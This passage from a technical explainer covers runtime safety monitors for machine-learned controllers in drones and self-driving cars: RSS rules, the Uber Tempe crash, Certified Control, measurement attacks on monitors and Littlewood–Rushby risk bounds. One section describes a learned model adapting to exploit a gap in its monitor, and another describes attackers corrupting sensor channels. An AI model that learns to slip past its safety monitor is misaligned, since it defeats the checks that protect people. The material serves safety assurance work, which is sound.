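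The whole-run bound needs its own evidence and must cover all the measured quantities together. Wan and colleagues point out that if 13 quantities each have a 95 per cent chance of lying within their ranges, and the errors are independent, there is only about a 51 per cent chance that all 13 lie within range.

The classic Simplex design is a special case in which the monitor has exact information about the state, checks one command at a time and applies a fixed rule. Γ is then zero, leaving only the design risk η.

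### Replacing the model without redoing the case

Wan and colleagues use the theorem to derive a rule for managing changes. Developers may retrain or replace the model without a new safety argument as long as the state estimate, the computation of the permitted set and the fallback do not change, and the no-bypass condition still holds. A worse model will trigger the fallback more often and complete less of its work, but the safety bound will stay the same.

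Evidence about a properly separated monitor can also carry over to a new network. Rushby's second benchmark for shared computers requires software in one partition, or protected section, to behave the same whatever runs in the others. If a computer meets it, engineers could test the monitor with a dummy program in place of the network and keep the results when they install a new network. They would still have to examine any data that the monitor and network exchange.

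For the drone's boundary argument, the rule works out as follows:

| Change | Can the argument stand? |
|---|---|
| Retraining the network with the same connections and its own processor | Yes |
| Switching to a planner that makes many proposals | Yes, if the gate certifies a whole set; no, if it tests each proposal with a fallible check |
| Moving the network to the monitor's processor | Not until engineers have shown that the network cannot affect the monitor's memory or timing |
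| Letting the network adjust motor settings | No, because this creates a new route to the motors |
| Using the network's position estimate in the monitor | No, because the monitor now relies on the network |

A new model can also invalidate evidence without changing any connection. Suppose engineers measured the position error only while the old network was flying. A new network might fly closer to tall buildings, where worse reception can increase the error. The error bound therefore has to hold for any way of flying that the monitor permits. Bounds based on physical limits to sensor noise can meet this requirement, but Wan and colleagues warn that calibrating an estimate on one controller's flights is not enough by itself.

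The evidence for the fallback must likewise cover any number of interventions. Suppose the drone's braking fails once in 100,000 stops, and the old network triggers one stop every 100 flight hours. Braking then fails about once in 10 million flight hours. A new network that triggers ten stops an hour would raise this to once in 10,000 hours with the same brakes. A rule that the drone must land after its third intervention would limit each flight to three such stops, so the risk of a braking failure would be at most 3 in 100,000 per flight, whichever network is installed.

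## When the monitor depends on uncertain sensing or on another model

The drone's boundary monitor needs only position and speed, which conventional instruments supply. Many other monitors need to know where people, vehicles and obstacles are, which often requires machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby classify guarded systems by whether the guard depends on machine learning. In an "assuredly guarded" system, the guard uses no machine learning, either to perceive the world or to choose an action, so engineers can assure it by conventional means. In an "unassuredly guarded" system, the guard depends on machine learning, usually for perception.

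The drone belongs to the first class as far as its boundary is concerned, while most self-driving cars belong to the second. Their guards work from a local model, the car's record of the road layout, vehicles and pedestrians around it. Neural networks usually build this record from cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. If the record is wrong, the guard gives the wrong answer even when its calculation is correct.

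### A sound rule with the wrong inputs

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop other cars from hitting it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident and that it allows for reasonable mistakes by others. Under its five rules, the car must not hit another car from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way, and it must take care where visibility is poor and avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

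The first rule requires a safe following distance. The formula is the drone's stopping calculation without the position error, less the distance the front car covers while it brakes:

d = v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b_r or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_f. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

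Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_r is 4 m/s² and b_f is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres while it responds and 55.1 metres while it brakes, and the front car covers 25 metres, so the safe distance is 40.4 metres.

When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the front car, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_f. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the following-distance part of RSS in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proves that it prevents collisions. Engineers can therefore verify the rule itself to a high standard.

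The rule still depends on assumptions about other drivers. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs 45.4 metres. To rule out every such surprise, an engineer would have to assume the front car could stop instantly, which would raise the distance to 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that normal traffic could not flow under such a rule. They want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others. The engineering association IEEE took up part of this task in its standard IEEE 2846-2022, which identifies the kinds of assumption a safety model should make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users but does not set the values.

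Errors in perception are harder to deal with than errors in these constants. Suppose the perception system reports that the front car is travelling at 20 m/s when its true speed is 15 m/s. The monitor accepts a gap of 40.4 metres, but the rear car needs 51.3 metres. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car does the least that the rule allows, they collide at about 34 km/h.

The result can be worse if the perception system misses the front car altogether. RSS calculates a separate limit on acceleration for each nearby road user and applies the strictest one. The monitor calculates no limit for a car that is missing from the local model, so the self-driving car can accelerate into that car while passing every check.

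### What Uber's car perceived in Tempe

The Uber collision of March 2018 shows how perception can fail even when the sensors work. The test car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 metres away, and its lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The automated driving system reported no sensor faults during the trip. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs how the software processed these detections. The entry for 1.2 seconds combines Bloomfield and Rushby's summary of the classifications with the NTSB's final report.

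| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
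| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Collision imminent |

The pedestrian was walking steadily across the road, pushing a bicycle. The software normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. For example, it gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. But each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions, which showed that she was crossing the road. It therefore never predicted her path.

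The software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Correct classification might not have solved the problem, because the software assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a pedestrian's path from their measured speed, if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

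By the time the software recognised the danger, it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking, and the software would not brake hard just to soften an impact. But there had been enough time to stop earlier. Braking at 7 m/s², the software's limit, stops a car travelling at 45 mph in about 29 metres, plus the distance it covers before the brakes take effect. Uber later told the NTSB that, by its own assessment, its revised software, which takes tracking history into account, would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

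An RSS monitor that used the same local model would probably have approved the car's commands until about 1.5 seconds before impact. Until then, the model contained an object that was either stationary outside the car's lane or travelling along another lane, and neither case required braking.

### Sensing without machine learning

One remedy is to add a guard with conventional sensing, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking when something solid is close ahead. Some emergency braking systems use machine learning, but a simple one does not need it. The guard does not classify the object, so changes in classification do not affect it.

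Bloomfield and Rushby consider such a backup the most credible basis for assurance, but they describe several limits. Forward collisions are only one kind of accident. One US study sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, and tests by the American Automobile Association found that emergency braking systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but did not prevent any side-on collisions at intersections. A guard acting at the last second may not need to distinguish all 37 categories, because it has only a few useful responses, mainly braking and swerving. Engineers would still have to show that it chooses the right response in time.

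Last-second responses are also abrupt. Suppose a car's main software recognises an empty cardboard box on the road and plans to drive over it. The radar guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard in moving traffic. The main software therefore has to allow for the guard's reactions, which can mean giving up a safe and efficient manoeuvre.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting a second learned system between the first and the conventional backup, as nuclear plants put a limitation system between normal control and emergency shutdown. This middle system would also treat the box as an unknown obstruction, but it would see it earlier and change lanes. RSS could serve as part of it. The safety case would rely on the conventional backup to prevent the collision, and on the learned system only to make emergency stops rare. Moderate evidence can support that smaller claim. However, this arrangement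 gives strong assurance only against hazards that the backup can detect and prevent by itself.

### Diverse sensors

Another remedy is to use several perception systems that fail in different ways. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect every object. If each subsystem dangerously misses an object in about 3 of every 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Developers could never test for the combined rate directly, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that recorded data from roughly 100,000 hours of driving would be enough to test for each subsystem's rate.

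The weak point is the assumption that the systems fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but they see no feasible way to demonstrate independence at this level, for the same reason that testing alone cannot demonstrate extreme reliability. They also doubt that the failures are independent, since some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. In San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian, who ended up beneath a Cruise self-driving taxi. The taxi then dragged the pedestrian several yards. Two perception systems from different developers would probably both lack training examples of such an event, which would make it a shared cause of failure.

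Engineers can also make the monitor's task easier than the main system's. The main system has to distinguish a cyclist from a parked car to predict where each will go. A monitor could detect objects without classifying them and surround each with a generous safety box. If Uber's car had carried such a monitor, separate from the main system, it could have kept tracking the pedestrian through every change of label. Engineers still need evidence that the monitor detects the objects, and the two systems' models of the car's surroundings will sometimes disagree, which can cause false alarms.

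Combining all the sensors into one local model avoids such disagreements but can introduce new errors. Uber's software combined its sensors using a priority scheme that favoured some tracking methods and recent observations. Bloomfield and Rushby instead propose software that uses its current model of the scene to predict the next sensor readings, then corrects the model when the predictions are wrong. If a car that the software has tracked for some time suddenly vanishes, the software might infer that an undetected white lorry is blocking the view, and slow down. This makes better use of past observations than Uber's scheme did, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect the assurance for its learned parts to remain weak.

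### A narrower operating domain

Developers can also avoid situations that their sensors handle badly by restricting the system's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which it may operate, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. The most effective restriction can remove the need for learned perception. A driverless shuttle bus that shares a street with pedestrians needs learned perception, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the same bus on an isolated track does not.

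For less drastic restrictions, they suggest dividing the domain into "micro-ODDs", each with its own simple guard. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic. On a motorway, the guard could use cameras and conventional image processing, rather than a neural network, to look further ahead and reduce speed earlier. A separate detector would have to recognise which conditions applied and select the right guard. The safety case would rely on this detector, although recognising a motorway is probably easier than recognising everything on it.

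A restriction helps only if something enforces it and actual conditions match it. Uber's software could not be engaged outside mapped routes, but the company left it to the operator to watch for other limits, such as heavy rain. No entry in the domain could have kept pedestrians off the road in Tempe, and a domain that assumed nobody crossed there would have been wrong. According to the NTSB, signs at the crash site directed people to the crosswalk, 380 feet away. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath. A count three months after the crash recorded 66 pedestrians in 24 hours along that stretch, though an event nearby probably increased the number.

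### Making the model show its evidence

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) proposes a design in which the main system does the difficult perception work and has to prove its result to a simple monitor. The paper argues that, to ensure safety, a monitor must be verifiable (simple enough to prove correct), tolerant (intervening only when necessary) and sensitive (preventing accidents across a wide range of ordinary conditions). It also argues that a monitor lacking some of these properties can still be useful.

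They doubt that a monitor with its own perception can have all three on the road. In snow, lidar pulses bounce off the flakes. A simple monitor that brakes for every nearby reflection will stop on an empty road, while one that waits until reflections fill a tenth of its view may miss a motorcycle. Software that distinguishes snow from motorcycles could solve this but would be much harder to verify.

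Certified Control takes advantage of the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. To continue driving, the main controller must give the monitor a certificate, which contains the proposed action and sensor readings that support it. In the lidar version, the process has four steps:

1. The lidar signs each reading cryptographically, so that the controller cannot alter or invent one.
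2. The controller removes the reflections it attributes to snow and selects readings that cover the lane ahead.
3. The monitor checks that every selected point is beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points extend across the whole lane, and that the gaps between them are small enough.
4. If any check fails, the monitor blocks the action.

A laser pulse that returns from a distant point must have had a clear path to it. If neighbouring points are at most 10 centimetres apart (an illustrative figure), any object within the stopping distance that is more than 10 centimetres wide and high would have blocked at least one pulse. The monitor can therefore rule out such an object without information about how the controller recognised the snow.

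Suppose the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and removes the branch's reflections. This leaves a hole in the pattern, so the monitor rejects the certificate and the car stops because evidence is missing. An RSS monitor would let the car continue if an object went undetected.

Wan and colleagues require the guarantee to hold whatever the model supplies. This is the general requirement behind the earlier rule that information from the model may make the monitor stricter but never more lenient. A set of genuine lidar points meets this requirement, even though the design might seem to break the rule, because no selection of such points can fill the hole that a large obstacle leaves.

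Jackson and colleagues tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the monitor accepted certificates when the way was clear. They then altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out thin obstacles, made from plastic cables, and the monitor rejected the resulting certificates.

The lidar monitor had 32 lines of code and the controller 2,162. Nearly all the controller's lines came from two general-purpose libraries, and only 98 were specific to producing certificates, so the difference in size partly reflects what Jackson and colleagues chose to count. Still, the safety argument has to cover only the monitor's 32 lines, plus the sensors and the basic controls. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code matches its specification. They also used an automated solver to check, for rows of up to 99 points, that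 a wide enough object must overlap a point.

In a second version, the monitor checks that proposed lane lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in a signed camera image. On recorded drives with openpilot, a driver-assistance program, it caught several errors, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. It also rejected correct lines that were faded or hidden behind other cars. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 3.6 metres.

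Bright reflections can also look like lane lines, and one on a concrete barrier had apparently misled a Tesla. A third version therefore used lidar to check that the lines were on the ground. It correctly rejected a line of tape on a raised platform, but it relied on the controller's own estimate of where the ground was, so the part of the controller that made this estimate still needed assurance.

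The lidar certificate has limits that matter on real roads:

- It cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, so the car may stop for either.
- It can miss a tall, thin pole, because it rules out only objects that exceed the gaps in both width and height.
- A controller fault can stop the car on an empty road, which may itself be dangerous.
- The test car did not sign its lidar readings. In separate timing trials, a simple scheme signed and checked 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds.

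The certificate also covers only the lane as it is now. In Tempe, the pedestrian walked in from the side, and Uber's software placed her partly in the car's path only 1.5 seconds before impact. Requiring a certificate that the lane was empty might have triggered braking at about that point, too late for a comfortable stop and perhaps to avoid hitting her. Earlier braking would have required evidence about objects approaching the lane. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding RSS rules for crossing traffic to the certificates, but the controller would then have to prove how other road users are moving as well as where they are.

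### When two situations look alike

Better software cannot extract information that the sensors do not provide. Wan and colleagues turn this into a limit on every possible monitor. Suppose the drone wants to pass within three metres of a shape on a roof at dusk. The pass is safe if the shape is a chimney and dangerous if it is a crouching roofer. Three numbers describe the monitor's position:

- α is an upper limit on the probability that the monitor permits any unsafe action when the shape is a roofer.
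- β is the highest acceptable probability that it refuses the close pass when the shape is a chimney.
- δ measures how well the readings distinguish the two cases. It is 0 if both produce the same pattern of readings and 1 if the readings never overlap.

The theorem is

α + β + δ ≥ 1

In words, if two situations look nearly alike but call for different decisions, no monitor can be both reliable and useful.

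When the shape is a roofer, the monitor permits the pass with probability at most α. Changing the roofer to a chimney can raise the probability of any decision by at most δ, because δ is the largest difference any test of the readings could reveal. The monitor therefore permits the pass beside a chimney with probability at most α + δ. To be useful, it must do so with probability at least 1 − β, so 1 − β cannot exceed α + δ.

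If δ is 0.1 and α is 0.001, the monitor can permit at most about 10 per cent of harmless passes. If the operator requires it to permit 90 per cent of them, it must also permit at least 80 per cent of the dangerous ones. A larger neural network would not change these limits, because the proof holds however the monitor processes its readings.

Looking for longer may help, because δ then refers to all the readings together. For sensors that respond linearly and have independent, bell-shaped noise, Wan and colleagues show that

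δ ≤ (√T / 2) × s

where T is the number of readings and s is the largest difference between the two situations in one reading, relative to the noise. If s is 0.1, δ is at most 0.05 after one reading and at most 0.5 after 100. If s is zero, no number of readings helps. The drone would need a different sensor, such as a thermal camera that can distinguish a warm body from cold brick.

Safe operation is still possible under the theorem. The site manager can close the roofs before take-off, which removes the dangerous possibility. The drone can choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as photographing the shape from ten metres away. Otherwise, it can engage the fallback. The boundary monitor already uses the second approach by allowing for a position error of 2 metres.

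### When someone corrupts the readings

Besides the noise and ambiguity discussed so far, an attacker can choose false readings to mislead the monitor, so the errors in these readings follow no fixed rate that engineers could measure. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* examines how many measurement streams, or channels, an attacker can control before the monitor's guarantee fails. In the paper's example, a learned controller balances the load between mobile-phone cells, and many of the measurements come from customers' handsets.

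In the simplest case, several sensors measure the same thing. If one receiver puts the drone 40 metres from the line and another puts it 20 metres away, the monitor cannot determine which is false. If an attacker corrupts one of three receivers, the other two still agree. Two false receivers out of three could agree on a wrong position, so protection against two false receivers requires five in total. In general, protection against q false receivers requires 2q + 1, so that one remains to give the position after any 2q are removed.

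The paper extends this to channels that measure different quantities over time. Its condition is that after removing any 2q channels, the remaining ones must still determine the quantity that the safety rule limits. In symbols,

N(A, C without Γ) ⊆ ker H, for every set Γ of 2q channels

The matrix A describes how the system's state changes from one step to the next, C describes how the state produces the readings, and H specifies which quantities matter for safety. N contains every difference between two states that would never appear in the remaining readings, however long the monitor ran. The kernel of H, written ker H, contains every difference that has no effect on the safety quantities. The condition therefore allows some differences to go undetected, as long as none of them affects safety.

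A monitor can tolerate more corrupted channels when it only has to check the safety rule than when it has to know the full state. In a simulated ring of six cells, it could tolerate one corrupted channel if it had to know the load on every cell, two if the rule concerned a single cell, and three if the rule concerned only the total load. For a rule about three neighbouring cells, it could again tolerate only one. Engineers therefore have a reason to state the safety property precisely, but they should not weaken it just to pass the test.

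Channels that the attacker cannot reach, such as counters that the network computes inside its own base stations, help even more. With three such counters in the simulated ring, the trusted readings alone were enough to determine the state, even if all six untrusted channels were false. Two adjacent counters protected the ring better than two on opposite sides. The result could differ in another network, so engineers have to calculate it for their own system.

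The condition guarantees safety only when the readings have no random noise, the monitor reacts without delay, and the monitor does not intervene until the system leaves a defined trigger region. With noise, the monitor can wrongly exclude the true state, so the guarantee holds only with the probability that it avoids this error. The condition is still necessary with noise, provided that the untrusted controller can push the system in a direction the monitor cannot detect.

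A more cautious monitor can stay safe even when the condition fails. It considers every state that could explain the readings and engages the fallback if any of them is too close to the limit. In a noise-free simulation with a safety limit of 1, a monitor that accepted one explanation, which the attacker could choose, let the load deviation reach 52.9. The cautious monitor kept it to 0.58. However, an attacker who can push the system as far as the trigger point can force the fallback at will. For the drone, this could let someone outside the fence stop every inspection.

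Cryptographic signatures show that a reading came from a particular sensor, but the sensor may have measured a false signal. If an attacker broadcasts imitation satellite signals, five satellite receivers on the drone may all report the same wrong position. The formula counts these as five corrupted channels, so the monitor would need at least six uncorrupted ones to outvote them. Installing on-site radio beacons that the attacker cannot imitate would be more practical. If the beacons alone can determine the distance to the line, the boundary monitor does not need the satellite receivers.

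## Putting numbers on the argument

An operator who accepts all five of the drone's claims may still want to know how often a drone will cross the line. Suppose the network heads for the road once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor, tested separately, misses one approach in 1,000. Multiplying the two figures gives one crossing in a million hours. But this is valid only if the monitor does as well on the approaches that the network gets wrong as on any others. (As before, the drone's figures are illustrative.)

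### Why the two failure rates do not multiply

Take the hazard of hitting a roofer, where the flying network and the person-detecting network both have to see the person. Suppose 99 approaches in 100 take place in clear air, where each network fails once in 10,000 approaches. The rest take place in fog, where each fails nine times in 100. Overall, each network fails about once in 1,000 approaches, so multiplication predicts that both will fail together once in a million. The true figure is

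0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.09² ≈ 0.000081

or 81 in a million. The networks fail independently within each kind of weather, but fog makes both of them worse at the same time, and nearly all the joint failures happen there.

Littlewood and Rushby give the general form for two systems A and B:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the overall failure probabilities, and θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities of failure in a particular situation. The covariance measures how much situations that are hard for one system also tend to be hard for the other. Testing each system separately gives p_A and p_B but not the covariance. Researchers who experimented with separately developed versions of the same program found that they could not assume the versions would fail independently. Collecting more hard cases may not solve the problem either, because such cases do not seem to become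 rarer as developers consider more of them, according to Bloomfield and Rushby.

### Sizewell B and the possibly perfect channel

Littlewood and Rushby's way around this problem came from a nuclear power station, Sizewell B in England. In the early 1990s, one of them helped assess its protection system, which has two parts. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it also tests its own hardware. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was that it fail on at most one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut the reactor down alone.

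For the secondary system, Littlewood and Rushby replace the failure rate with the probability that the system contains any fault. They call a system "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, even if it departs from its detailed specification in harmless ways. They leave out random hardware failures, which engineers can add separately.

The derivation has five lines:

1. P(no shutdown when needed) = P(primary fails and secondary fails)
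2. = P(primary fails, and secondary is imperfect and fails)
3. ≤ P(primary fails, and secondary is imperfect)
4. = P(primary fails, given that secondary is imperfect) × P(secondary is imperfect)
5. = P(primary fails) × P(secondary is imperfect)

Line 2 holds because a perfect system does not fail. Line 3 drops the condition that the secondary fails, which amounts to assuming that an imperfect secondary fails whenever the primary does. This is very pessimistic, but it avoids having to estimate the covariance. Line 4 follows from the definition of conditional probability.

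Line 5 is the crucial step. A fault in the secondary is a fixed part of its design, so it is no more likely to exist on a hard demand than on an easy one. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain this with two urns in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (2017). One urn holds a ball for every demand the reactor could face, coloured black if the primary fails on that demand. The other holds a ball for every program that engineers could have written for the secondary, coloured black if the program is faulty. Drawing a black ball from one urn does not affect the draw from the other.

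The derivation treats both probabilities as known, whereas assessors have only estimates, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If the primary fails in a test, they may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both systems. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for causes that defeat both systems, and assume that the reactor is certain to go without a needed shutdown if one exists:

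P(no shutdown when needed) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are now the assessors' estimates for the case where no common cause exists. Littlewood and Rushby consider C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻² plausible for a well-designed system. With these values, the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

The value of C comes from claim limits, which are the lowest failure probabilities assessors will accept, however good the evidence looks. UK assessors commonly set the limit for any system at around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, and guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends 10⁻⁵ for common causes. With C at 10⁻⁵, no improvement to either system can bring the total below 10⁻⁵. Zhao and colleagues mention a claim of 10⁻⁹ for the combined control and instrumentation safety systems of the UK version of the European Pressurised Reactor. The formula could support that figure only if assessors accepted a value of C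 at least 10,000 times smaller than the recommended limit.

Andrey Povyakalo and Littlewood later found a method that does not use C to account for the links between assessors' doubts. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95 per cent confident that P_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that P_B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be 85 per cent confident that the combined probability is below 10⁻⁸. That bound does not cover the remaining 15 per cent of doubt, so 10⁻⁸ is not an estimate of the average failure probability.

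### The bound for a monitored model

A reactor protection system waits for a demand, but the drone's network flies all the time. Littlewood and Rushby apply the same steps to a short interval of operation and divide by its length, which turns the probability into a rate:

rate of missed violations ≤ M + F × P

M is the rate of violations missed because of shared causes, such as a faulty sensor that gives both the model and the monitor wrong data. F is the rate at which the model would break the safety property if nothing stopped it, and P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect.

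| M per hour | F per hour | P | Bound per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 10⁻³ | about 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |

The first row gives about one crossing in 18 years for a fleet that flies 50,000 hours a year. The second row assumes that the network heads for the road every hour, which is close to giving the model no credit. This makes the bound about a thousand times worse. Getting back to the first row's figure would require a P of about 10⁻⁶, far below the range of 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ that Littlewood and Rushby consider credible. A safety case that claims one crossing in a million hours on this basis therefore relies on the network, even if it is written as though it does not.

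The drone's 2,000 test hours could support an F of 10⁻³, since the formula for failure-free running implies an average rate of 1/2,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. But those hours apply only to the network that flew them, so the operator has to collect the evidence for F again if it retrains the network. That removes the envelope argument's attraction, which was the freedom to change the model.

The operator can keep that freedom by instead making a claim about P, the probability that the monitor is imperfect. A perfect monitor never misses a violation, so the probability that a monitor fault ever leads to a crossing is at most P, whatever the network does and however long the fleet flies. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about software in general. With P = 10⁻³, the chance that the whole fleet never has such a crossing is at least 99.9 per cent. In Wan and colleagues' bound, which also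 leaves out the model, P would be part of the design risk η.

Because every drone in the fleet runs the same monitor, the average rate also does not show how the risk is distributed. In the first row, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the monitor is sound and that crossings come only from shared causes, about once in 200 years. There is a 0.1 per cent chance that the monitor is faulty, in which case the fleet could have up to 50 crossings a year until someone finds the fault.

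In the last two rows, shared causes dominate, so cutting the probability that the monitor is imperfect by a factor of ten lowers the bound by only about 8 per cent. The operator would do better to spend its money on a second way of measuring position. Littlewood and Rushby expect good design to make M smaller than C could be for a reactor, because the monitor is so different from the system it watches that assessors' doubts about the two should be largely separate. But a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour still means one failure in 10 million hours, and nobody can test a drone's receiver for that long.

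M also has to include cases where the line is in the wrong place for the bound to cover every crossing. Littlewood and Rushby define M by shared mechanisms, such as sensors, and count a monitor as perfect if it correctly enforces the property engineers gave it. They treat the choice of property as a separate reliability question, because a property may match the real danger better in some situations than in others.

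### False alarms and total risk

A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby's bound for this is

rate of false alarms ≤ M₂ + R × P₂

M₂ is the rate of false alarms from shared mechanisms, P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that can cause false alarms, and R is the false-alarm rate if it has such a fault. F does not appear, because a better model does not reduce false alarms from a faulty monitor. If false alarms have serious consequences, P₂ may therefore have to be very small, perhaps 10⁻⁶. But if tests show that R is at most about 10⁻³, a P₂ of about 10⁻³ may be enough.

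With c₁ as the cost of a missed violation and c₂ as the cost of a false alarm, the total risk is

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M + F × P) + c₂ × (M₂ + R × P₂)

Suppose a crossing costs £5 million and an interrupted inspection costs £200. With the first row's values, missed violations add £5.50 per flight hour to the expected cost. If M₂ is 10⁻³ per hour, R is 0.1 per hour and P₂ is 10⁻², false alarms add £0.40. An operator could accept many more false alarms to prevent a few crossings, provided braking to a hover is safe.

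A guarantee about one kind of error does not cover the other. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor for functions of a system's state that should decrease on average if the system behaves as intended. The monitor keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen threshold over the whole period of observation, but the evidence for its accuracy is only experimental. A safety case could use the false-alarm guarantee in the second bound but not in the first.

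### When the model learns from the monitor

Line 5 of the derivation requires that a fault in the monitor does not make the model more likely to fail. This is reasonable if separate teams build the two, but several methods train the model with the monitor in place. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) keeps a shield active during and after learning. In *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (2022), the controller learns to avoid actions that activate the safety controller. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) uses data from the safety controller to adjust a trained controller so that it needs fewer interventions or none. These methods can make operation smoother, but they also let the model adapt to the monitor's faults.

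Littlewood and Rushby's proof does not cover this case, so the following is an extension of their reasoning. In terms of the urns, the program drawn for the monitor now changes the colours of the balls in the model's urn. The bound stays valid if F is replaced by the model's failure rate when the monitor has a fault:

rate of missed violations ≤ M + F_imperfect × P

Suppose that behind a sound monitor, the drone's network learns to stay away from the line and would cross it only once in 1,000 hours. Suppose also that behind the flawed monitor from the earlier example, which leaves half a second unchecked after each intervention, the network learns to use that gap once an hour. Then F_imperfect is 1, and the bound rises from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻³.

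Engineers could easily overlook this if they estimated F by counting interventions, because the monitor does not intervene in situations it misses. They would need an independent record of the drone's position, such as tracking from the ground. They could also train the network behind a separately written monitor, although the two monitors might share a mistake. The safest course is to use the claim that does not involve F.

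A planner that retries until the monitor accepts a proposal causes less trouble here than it would for a check with random errors. A perfect monitor rejects every unsafe proposal, however many the planner makes, and the bound already assumes that an imperfect monitor rejects none. An engineer who assumed that a faulty monitor still catches 95 per cent of violations would lose this protection against retries. F must count every decision at which the planner makes any unsafe proposal, even if it does so only after a false alarm.

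Training can reduce a monitor's effectiveness even if the model never learns to exploit it. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022) simulated the testing of a vehicle with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. They found that making the controller safer through further training could make the monitor less effective, and could even make the vehicle less safe overall. For example, suppose a controller makes 100 dangerous errors and the monitor catches 90. After retraining, the controller makes only 50, but they are of a kind that the monitor often misses. It catches 30, so the number of missed errors doubles from 10 to 20.

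This shows that the bound can fall while the actual risk rises. The bound still holds, because it assumes that a faulty monitor catches nothing and so allows for 100 missed errors before retraining and 50 afterwards. To find out whether an update made the vehicle safer, an operator has to test the controller and monitor together.

### Evidence for a small P

Littlewood and Rushby would support a small P with a formal specification that captures the critical properties, a proof that the software meets it, and tests that produce no failures. Assessors must then judge how much the analysis left out. A proof about the algorithm does not cover the compiled program, and even one that does may leave out the sensors. The proof tools may also contain errors.

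A failure in the final tests disproves the claim that the channel is perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby want engineers to then replace the whole channel. If a final test of the drone's monitor revealed a reversed comparison, its developers could not just correct the comparison and keep the old value of P.

Zhao and colleagues report that, under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an infinite number of successful tests does not increase confidence that a program is perfect. The program might have a nonzero failure probability that is too small for the tests to reveal.

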